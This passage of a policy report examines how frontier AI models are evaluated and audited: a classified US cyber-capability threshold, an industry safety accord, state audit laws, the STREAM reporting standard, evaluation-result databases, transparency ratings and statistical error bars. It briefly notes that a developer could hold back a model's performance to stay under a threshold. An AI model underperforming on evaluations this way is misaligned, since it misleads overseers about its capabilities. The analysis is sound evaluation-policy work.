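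The administration had finished the framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The public therefore knows the outline given in the order, but not the tasks, the harness, the threshold or which models have crossed it.

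It is also unclear how voluntary the process is in practice, since a developer might reasonably join a review to avoid harsher government action. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes informal pressure on developers while officials were still writing the framework. During those weeks, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for two weeks. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that government involvement in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

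### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

Secrecy is easier to justify in cyber testing than in most other kinds. A realistic cyber benchmark is a collection of working attacks, some of which may exploit unpatched flaws. Publishing it would help attackers and let developers train on the answers. A developer that knew the precise threshold could also hold back just enough to stay below it. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle.

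A secret test can make results more comparable for the people who see them. If every participating developer takes the same test under the same conditions, officials will be able to compare results in a way that Anthropic's and OpenAI's public reports in September did not allow. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But the White House has not said whether the harness, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards are the same for every developer, so outsiders can't tell whether even the officials have comparable results.

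Outsiders also can't check how the government accounts for chance in test results. Suppose the test has 100 independent tasks and a model must solve 50 of them to qualify. A model with a 45% chance of solving each task will still reach 50 in about 18% of runs. The NSA may well repeat the test or set a margin around the threshold, as a careful agency would, but there is no published rule that a developer could cite to contest a result.

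The classified result also can't give customers and foreign governments the common reference point that the public reports lack. OpenAI has published a definition of the "Critical" level that it says Astra reached, but nobody outside the process can tell whether a Critical model would also count as a covered frontier model, or whether one of Anthropic's models would qualify on the same test.

De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the US government has published the limits that trigger those controls, such as the bit length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company can therefore tell whether the rule applies to its product. De Mooy suggests officials could likewise publish a list of cyber abilities that trigger a review.

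The comparison is useful but imperfect, because an engineer can read a key's length from the design, whereas a threshold such as "finds unknown flaws without human help" means little until someone has chosen the software, the tools and the number of attempts. To make the threshold as clear as a bit length, the government would have to publish those conditions too, which it could probably do without releasing the tasks. NIST's AITE programme, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), already separates test conditions from tasks. A classified cyber test could do the same, with an outside summary of its error rate.

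### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep its models from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. The company also works with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure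 that problems get fixed.

The companies promise to meet and establish "standards and best practices" for safety. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor.

The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. One developer might set its threshold for dangerous cyber capability at a low score and another at a high one, and both could pass. Such an audit can usefully catch a broken control, but customers could not conclude from it that two companies with clean audits are equally safe.

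The signatories acknowledge that it may later make sense to turn the commitments into laws or regulations. The administration has not yet explained how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The accord may improve comparability mainly through the companies' meetings, if the companies agree on tests and publish them. Developers know the models best and could move faster than a standards committee, but they would be choosing the tests for their own products.

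### Auditors under state law

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo outside audits every year from 2028. California's SB 53 only requires them to disclose the extent to which they used third parties. Even with yearly audits, a developer may release several models between audits.

The value of an audit depends on who may carry it out. California's AB 1405 addresses this with a state registry for AI auditors. A registry makes it easier to see who is doing the work and to trace complaints about an auditor, but being registered is weak evidence of skill. Someone would still have to test whether the auditor can elicit a model's dangerous capabilities or notice a misconfigured evaluation harness.

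An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Developers would have had a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also to choose the least demanding certifier, a danger familiar from other industries that relied on self-testing or let companies choose their testers. A common test set by someone other than the certifiers would reduce that danger, because a lenient certifier could not change the questions.

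### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see models the company uses internally and watch tests as they happen. This would address a serious limitation of audits that look only at finished products.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) responds to these promises by distinguishing access from evidence and discussing how to make the results useful. An evaluator who attends every meeting may still have no evidence of what a model can do if the company picks the tests. To produce evidence that others can weigh, the evaluator needs to choose or repeat a test, record the conditions and report unwelcome results.

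Independent evaluation also depends on the companies' goodwill. The Associated Press notes that AI developers can limit independent evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An evaluator who expects to need access again next year has some reason to soften its criticism. A contract that protects publication and makes dismissal difficult would help, as would funding from a source other than the developer.

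The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to provide accreditation, funding and independence for AI evaluation. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test models, but only by agreement with the developers. The federation therefore overstates the problem when it says that safety claims for AI systems still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select, but the dependence it wants to address is real.

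### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information. Audits vary widely, and the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence each one deserves.

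AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and is recommended as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the company.

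At the two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take even less on trust. An AAL-4 audit would let them rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and call for research and pilots to change this. So for some time, even under a demanding audit law, an auditor's opinion will depend partly on the developer's honesty.

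Suppose a developer claims that its model solves 10% of a set of dangerous cyber tasks. An auditor who relies on the company's logs might confirm that the report matches them. An auditor with more access could rerun the tasks with better tools and find that the model solves 30%. Both could say that they had "audited" the claim. Attaching an assurance level to each opinion would show readers how thoroughly each auditor had checked it.

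Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to define metrics and criteria, so that they don't merely confirm the approach the company has chosen. This protects against developers choosing flattering tests, but it makes results harder to compare if every auditor designs a different test. A common regime could require a shared core of tests at every company and let auditors add their own where they see a particular danger.

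Their other recommendations would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms and wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. An audit would state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions change, for example after a model update. They also recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation.

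Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or test products, so they may have an interest in a larger audit market. But the paper acknowledges that the field is immature and claims that the top two levels are out of reach, which is unlikely to help sell audits. A legislator in Illinois or Washington still faces the problem of requiring audits before many people can do them well.

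### Who should apply the classified standard

Government testing also raises the question of independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. Without outside validation, the federation argues, nobody with the relevant expertise can catch the agency's errors.

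The order's wording is slightly less clear than this suggests. It has the NSA's director determine the threshold in consultation with other officials, but elsewhere it speaks only of developers engaging "the Federal Government" to find out whether their models qualify. Since the framework is secret, the public can't see how the agencies divide the work. The federation's concern remains even if several agencies share the work, because all belong to the same executive branch and none has to publish its reasoning.

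The federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and staff experienced in cybersecurity, and limits on outside work keep them from depending on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform, so that a company refused early access could see what it lacked.

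This would remove the conflict of interest that comes from depending on AI developers, but the research centres would still depend on federal sponsors, including the agencies whose work they would check. An assessor could still find a mistake in the grading or an unreliable threshold, but it might find it harder to tell an important sponsor that the whole test was badly designed. Publishing the assessor's general conclusions, or giving them to Congress, would offer some protection.

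There is a good case for keeping the decision itself inside government. Intelligence agencies know which systems adversaries attack and what methods those adversaries already have, so they can judge what a model would add in a way a private auditor can't. Some of this knowledge is too sensitive to share with a developer's contractor. Each additional assessor also takes time from a 30-day review and adds another way secrets could leak. Officials who ask a company to wait are accountable to elected leaders, whereas a private auditor is accountable mainly to its client.

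These arguments are strongest for decisions about threats and release. They are weaker for the reliability of the benchmark, which an outsider with a security clearance can examine without deciding any policy. Central control also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors. It seems better for the government to keep the final decision and for someone else to check the measurements, provided that the checker can report a failure to people outside the agency.

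### CAISSI's money, leadership and influence

Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, although it would be the obvious civilian body to do the checking. The order gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, a consulting role, while the security agencies and the Treasury lead the work.

CAISSI has $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller gap, with the UK institute having almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two comparisons may cover different budgets or periods. Either way, a centre this size would struggle to test every major American model repeatedly under several harnesses, let alone design new tests and check other people's.

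The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as the centre's acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

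CAISI has respected technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI. Its greater weakness is that nobody has to act on its findings. According to Transformer, the centre apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government took the model offline, but its evaluation seems to have had little influence on that decision. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their models that summer listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American centre. This difference may reflect what the companies chose to publish, or secret work by the centre, so it is only a rough sign of each institute's contribution.

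### The halt in publication

On 8 November 2026, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity, told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

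The halt in publication was already five months old when the reporting line became news. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος described the halt on 11 June in *Κυβέρνηση Τραμπ* (2026), crediting the Wall Street Journal. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in the Hindustan Times, gives a fuller account and identifies its informants only as people familiar with the matter. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. The centre continued to test models internally.

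By that account, the halt applied only to assessments of particular models, which is narrower than the November report might suggest. It is also harder to explain, because the stated reason was the order's implementation and the administration said in August that it had finished the framework. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports that month, and in November the centre had still not resumed. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so the reason for the continued silence is unknown.

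NIST has kept publishing on evaluation, so it is too broad to say that the whole agency has "stopped publishing its research". Its output in October and November included the draft guide to uplift studies of 24 November, and Scale AI released the DualChem benchmark through its partnership with CAISSI. But the guide helps other organisations run tests, and Scale published the DualChem results itself. Neither replaces the missing assessments, which gave the public an official account of how particular models performed and compared with one another.

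## Audits of published evaluation reports

While the American testing centre keeps its assessments of models private, the public has to rely mainly on what developers publish about their own tests. Since 2025, some researchers have checked individual test results against a reporting standard, some have collected hundreds of thousands of scores, and others have rated companies on their openness or safety policies. Scores were easy to find, but the details needed to interpret them were often missing.

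### The STREAM standard

STREAM, the framework for reporting chemical and biological tests, dates from August 2025. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it from an earlier checklist that one of them had written. Three members of the team wrote separate drafts, merged them and asked 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies for comments. Five people also tested a near-final version on two model reports to see how consistently different graders would apply it.

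The first version has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What a reader should be able to find |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would cause concern, an example question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, the effort made to get the best performance |
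| Model performance | 3 | The score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, likely improvements, time for review, disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives. If software grades the answers, for example, the criteria on human graders don't apply.

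For each criterion, a report earns half a point if it gives all the information that STREAM lists as the minimum, a full point if it also gives all or most of a longer list, and nothing otherwise. For example, a report that gives a confidence interval but not the number of runs would get half a point for uncertainty. Graders apply the first five categories to each test separately and the sixth once to the whole report.

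Only information in the model report itself counts. If a benchmark's original paper gives expert scores, the developer gets credit for them only if its report repeats them. This spares readers from searching through several documents for the evidence behind one safety claim. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies every applicable criterion.

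Developers can use a three-page template to meet the standard. They fill in the first part once, with the threats they considered, the model versions they tested, their usual test settings and their overall conclusion. They fill in the second part again for each test. Most of it consists of sentences with blanks, and many criteria need only a few sentences, so the template should add little work for a team that has already run a careful test.

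STREAM grades only how developers report their tests, so a developer can get full marks for clearly describing a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

### One score with and without its context

The sample texts in STREAM describe an invented model, Apex 2.7. They cover more than one test, but they fit together well enough for a reader to follow one score through the template.

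Readers who see only that a model scores 47.3% on a biology benchmark can't tell whether to worry. They don't know how hard the questions are, how well people do on them or how much effort the testers put into getting a good performance from the model.

The template first requires a description of the test, which has 48 multi-part questions and awards a point for each laboratory step that the model describes correctly. It then requires the uncertainty in the score. The 47.3% is an average over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The model's best run scored 68.8%.

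In the human comparison, fifteen scientists with doctorates averaged 62%, with eight hours to finish and internet access but no AI tools. At this point the model looks weaker than the experts.

The template also calls for results under other conditions. Better supporting software raises the model's average to 52.6%. With higher limits on time and length as well, and the best of five answers counted for each question, it reaches 63.7%, about level with the experts. The developer could truthfully have published either 47.3% or 63.7% as the model's score. One weakness of the higher figure is that the testers picked out the highest-scoring answer, while each expert sat the test once. A real attacker would have to recognise the best answer without a marking scheme.

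In another sample text, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, and that a higher score would call for more testing. If the same rule applied to this test, the 47.3% score would count as strong evidence that the model lacks that skill, while the 63.7% score would call for more testing. To check the developer's conclusion, a reader therefore needs the threshold, the date the developer set it and the test conditions that produced the score.

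### Three model reports measured against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025, applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports came out in spring 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, but only one did the first round of grading for Gemini. The paper's three authors then discussed each judgement, voted on the few remaining disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

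The study counted 23 criteria, apparently because it treated alternatives such as human and automated grading as a single criterion. Sixteen were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met. No report met the remaining seven. None included example questions, gave full details of elicitation, or specified the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

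Individual tests had more gaps than these totals suggest. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and Google met 5 of 19 for its best-documented test.

The companies often left out different things. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each could have improved its report by adding the information a competitor included.

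An evaluation report can mislead a careful reader by omitting a test's limitations. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one answer, which suggests that o3 was no better. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have known about that recommendation, but it could have told readers that the version it used might be too easy to separate the two models.

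Gaps in a published evaluation report are hard for outsiders to fill. The study added published expert scores to Google's results and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had. The study acknowledges this in a note, but a reader who missed the note would think Gemini did better against the experts than the evidence shows.

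All three authors had helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard. The model reports predated STREAM, so the companies could not have known its criteria. The findings show what relatively open developers left out in early 2025, but they are weak evidence about how system cards from September 2026 would score.

### Every Eval Ever, a common record for results

A template like STREAM's helps someone who reads one report closely, but comparing thousands of results requires a machine-readable format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong without one. Meta's LLaMA 65B model has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The testers had used different harnesses, which readers could not tell from the scores alone.

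Every Eval Ever is a schema, meaning a fixed list of named fields, for storing results as JSON, a text format that software can read. Its makers, a group of researchers called the EvalEval Coalition, launched it in February 2026. Each record covers one run of a test and has up to five blocks:

- **Source:** who ran the test, and whether that was the developer, an independent party or the people contributing the record
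- **Model:** which model they tested, and through which provider or software they ran it
- **Configuration:** settings such as temperature and the number of samples
- **Results:** the score, the scoring rule and any margin of error
- **Individual answers:** an optional file of prompts, outputs and scores for each question

A separate field records whether higher or lower scores are better. A score of 0.31 is poor on a coding test but good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better. People can usually tell which applies, but a program that combines thousands of scores needs this field to interpret them correctly.

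The project supplies converters for three common testing packages, including the UK institute's Inspect, because few people would retype old results into a new form. Another program then checks that each record has the required fields in the right format. It can catch a missing model name but not a false score entered in the right format.

The project accepts incomplete records. If a source doesn't give the temperature, the contributor leaves the field out and the schema doesn't fill in a default. Batzner and colleagues chose this approach because a stricter rule would have excluded many existing results. The disadvantage is that the collection contains many scores that nobody can safely compare, although users can at least see what is missing. The collection keeps conflicting results side by side, including both results for LLaMA. Contributors can't overwrite an accepted record and have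 to issue a correction or retraction instead.

By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results from 31 reporting formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that contributors can also send a score to the model's page on Hugging Face, with a link back to the full record. Someone choosing a model could then check the conditions under which a score was produced, even if they had not heard of the repository.

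### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns these records into pages that people can read. The team released it in June 2026 after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The system combines the run records with descriptions of the benchmarks and basic facts about the models. According to the abstract, it covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the main text gives 101,955). These totals are smaller than the repository's, perhaps partly because the system merges different names for the same model.

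The system places every score on a path with up to five levels: the family of related benchmarks, the collection that published the score, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as published in a collection by the company Artificial Analysis. It isn't directly comparable with another model's score on the whole of MATH, because the two scores cover different sets of questions.

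Each page then shows four signals:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the record includes the basic settings for repeating the test
- **Completeness:** how much of the benchmark's documentation exists
- **Provenance:** who reported the score, and what known risks of misinterpretation or misuse come with the benchmark
- **Comparability:** whether scores differ across set-ups or organisations

The system shows researchers the names of the missing fields and gives other readers a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

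When Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to the whole collection, they found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting. For an ordinary test, the basic settings are only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For an agentic test, they also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. Every agentic result lacked both the plan and the limits.

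Developers' own reports had the largest gaps. The collection contained results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records included only 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' included 0.0%. Both groups reported on the same models and benchmarks, so the difference can't come from one group having chosen tests that were harder to document.

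The zero may still overstate how much developers leave undisclosed. Many records come from leaderboards and other published pages, so settings that a developer mentioned in a footnote or an appendix may never have reached the database. The figure does show that a program collecting developers' scores would find none of the basic settings next to them.

The documentation of benchmarks looked equally thin, though this partly reflects how much material the project had collected so far. The median benchmark had about three of the 28 fields in the schema (10.7%). Reuel and colleagues had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably had no description in the system.

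For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no published outside result that could reveal a problem. Of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 showed a difference of more than 5%. The system applies the same 5% threshold to every test, whatever its size, so chance could explain some of these differences.

Results that came only from developers made up 15.1% of the agentic category, compared with 0.8% of the safety category. The low safety figure is less reassuring than it looks because a public collection can't include the many biological and cyber tests that developers keep private.

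### Rating companies on their openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies instead of individual results. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), uses 100 indicators on subjects including training data, energy use, risk testing and the effects of a model after release.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored 13 companies, after the team contacted 23. Seven of the 13 submitted their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. AI agents helped search for information, and a person reviewed everything they found.

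The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all scored in the middle. Companies generally reported many evaluations but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

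The fall from 58 to about 41 is partly due to changes in how the index was scored and which companies it covered. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter requirements for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. But some of the decline was a real loss of openness. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

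The score also depends on how much work a company puts into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them at length with the team scored considerably higher. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that the results mainly reflect how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than industry-wide incentives. If so, a legal duty to report might change more than another ranking.

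### Rating safety frameworks

A safety framework, unlike a model report, sets out a company's promises, such as which risks it will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for the organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

The assessment scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score was published with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement, so readers who disagree with a score can see its basis.

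Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. To test whether the scores were low only because the standard was too strict for a young industry, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore concerned things that at least one competitor had already promised to do.

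Vague wording was a common fault. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many frameworks used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A company can hardly violate a framework worded this way. Companies may have more reason to write vaguely where the law penalises them for violating their frameworks, as California's does.

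Stelling and colleagues acknowledge limits to their assessment. They scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. They checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality, and the scoring required subjective judgement. The standard came from earlier work by one of the authors, so another group of experts might have weighted the criteria differently.

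Both company ratings share STREAM's main weakness, since they count what a company discloses without checking whether it is true. A company could score well by openly describing poor tests, or by making detailed promises that it doesn't keep. Grading of this kind would have missed OpenAI's HealthBench error, because someone has to repeat the test or examine the logs to find a false figure.

### What to publish and what to withhold

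Some omissions from evaluation reports protect the public. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute says it thinks evaluators may need to withhold hazardous datasets, methods for getting around safeguards, and ordinary test questions that could end up in training data. It also wants evaluators to disclose more about systems that pose greater risks.

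Evaluators can withhold a hazardous dataset and instead publish an account of how they built and checked it, perhaps with some invented examples. They can give a general description of methods that defeat safeguards. ISED thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large share of ordinary test questions, since a developer could use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

ISED suggests deciding what to share according to the audience, and distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developers. The decision also has to depend on the material, because these audiences cannot be ranked by how much each should see. A developer needs to know how testers broke its safeguards so that it can repair them, but it is the last party that should see the questions in a held-out test. The following table applies ISED's advice by both audience and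 material.

| Material | Public | Trusted testing body | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions | How the evaluator built the test, and a redacted or invented example | Full set, after vetting | Only what it needs to fix a problem |
| Methods that defeat safeguards | General description | Full method | Full method |
| Questions of a held-out test | A small sample | Full set | The same sample as the public |
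| Settings, number of runs and margin of error | All, unless a setting is itself hazardous | All | All |

Under STREAM, a developer can leave a sensitive detail out of its public report without losing points if the report confirms that an independent party, such as a government institute, has received the detail, and if that party provides a statement about it. Readers might learn, for example, that an institute had examined the elicitation methods and found them adequate, without learning the methods themselves.

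This arrangement works only if the independent party can speak freely. It is unclear whether the American centre could still sign such a statement for a developer's report, and private evaluators depend on developers for access. If two companies show their details to two different bodies, each body can vouch for one test, but nobody can say whether the two scores are comparable. To establish that, one body would have to see both sets of details, or the two bodies would have to check against the same written procedure.

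Safety concerns also explain only a small part of the omissions the audits found. Publishing the temperature, the number of runs or the scores of human experts would rarely help anyone build a weapon. Companies may have commercial reasons for keeping some elicitation methods secret, but ISED's list of material to withhold covers safety and the validity of tests, not business advantage. When a field is blank, readers can't tell which reason applies or whether the developer forgot to fill it in. A common format could require developers to give a reason for each omission and name the body that holds the missing detail.

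### The minimum set of fields

ISED warns that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming or limit innovation, and it wants templates to stay flexible. One way to do this is to fix a small core of fields and let evaluators add the rest in their own words. Tests of dangerous capabilities would also need the state of the safeguards and a human or other baseline, both of which STREAM requires. The core itself would not need much negotiation, because STREAM, the Canadian advice and the linked records of Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards already have these fields in common, in one form or another:

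- the purpose of the test, and the ability or risk it measures
- the name of the benchmark, and which of its questions the evaluator used
- the exact version of the model
- the harness and its settings, including prompts, tools, temperature and limits
- the scoring rule, and who or what graded the answers
- the score, with its margin of error
- the people or organisations behind the test, and their relationship to the developer
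- the known limits on what the score can show

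## Statistical theory: when two scores can be compared

Two developers can both report "80%, plus or minus 4 points" and mean different things by the margin. One margin may cover only random variation in the model's answers, while the other also covers random variation in the choice of questions. To compare the scores, a reader needs to know which sources of variation each margin covers.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

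*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained.

If a model answers each of 200 virology questions a thousand times, the tester knows the model's benchmark accuracy almost exactly. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain, because another 200 questions of the same kind might have been slightly easier or harder.

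Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of a score, as an estimate of generalised accuracy, is

(V + W/K) / n

V measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and W measures how much its answers to the same question vary. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so V does not contribute to the variance. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

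In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. A test of 200 such questions would have these margins of error, in percentage points either way:

| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.0 |

Only more questions can reduce the last 4 points.

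A regulator who wants to know what a model can do outside the test needs generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the exact questions matter, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The developer of the higher-scoring model in such a pair could truthfully claim that it did better on that test, without having good evidence that it was better at that kind of question.

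The theory treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, which Miller describes as hypothetical and unseen. In practice, people write and select the questions, often for their difficulty. Generalised accuracy therefore applies at most to other questions that people might write and select in the same way.

### Generalised linear mixed models

Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), which other fields have used for years. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, for example, explains how analysts in defence testing use them to account for good and bad days while drawing conclusions beyond the few days they observed. In an AI benchmark, questions take the place of days.

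A simple version has the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance that an AI model answers a given question correctly, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The left side turns p, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value. The formula is "mixed" because it treats each ability as fixed and the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. An AI model with an ability of 1.39 has an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty, 50% on one with a difficulty of 1.39, and 94% on one with a difficulty of −1.39.

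NIST applied GLMMs to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, chemistry was particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. By contrast, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that estimated difficulty on MATH-500 generally rose with the human labels. A testing body that replaces leaked questions with new ones therefore can't rely on labels alone to keep the test equally hard.

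GLMMs can also separate average success from reliability, which researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to measure. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. NIST found that the models' results on the table task were more consistent within each question, but varied more between questions, than on the fallacy task. If two models have the same average, an attacker who can retry gains more from the less consistent one.

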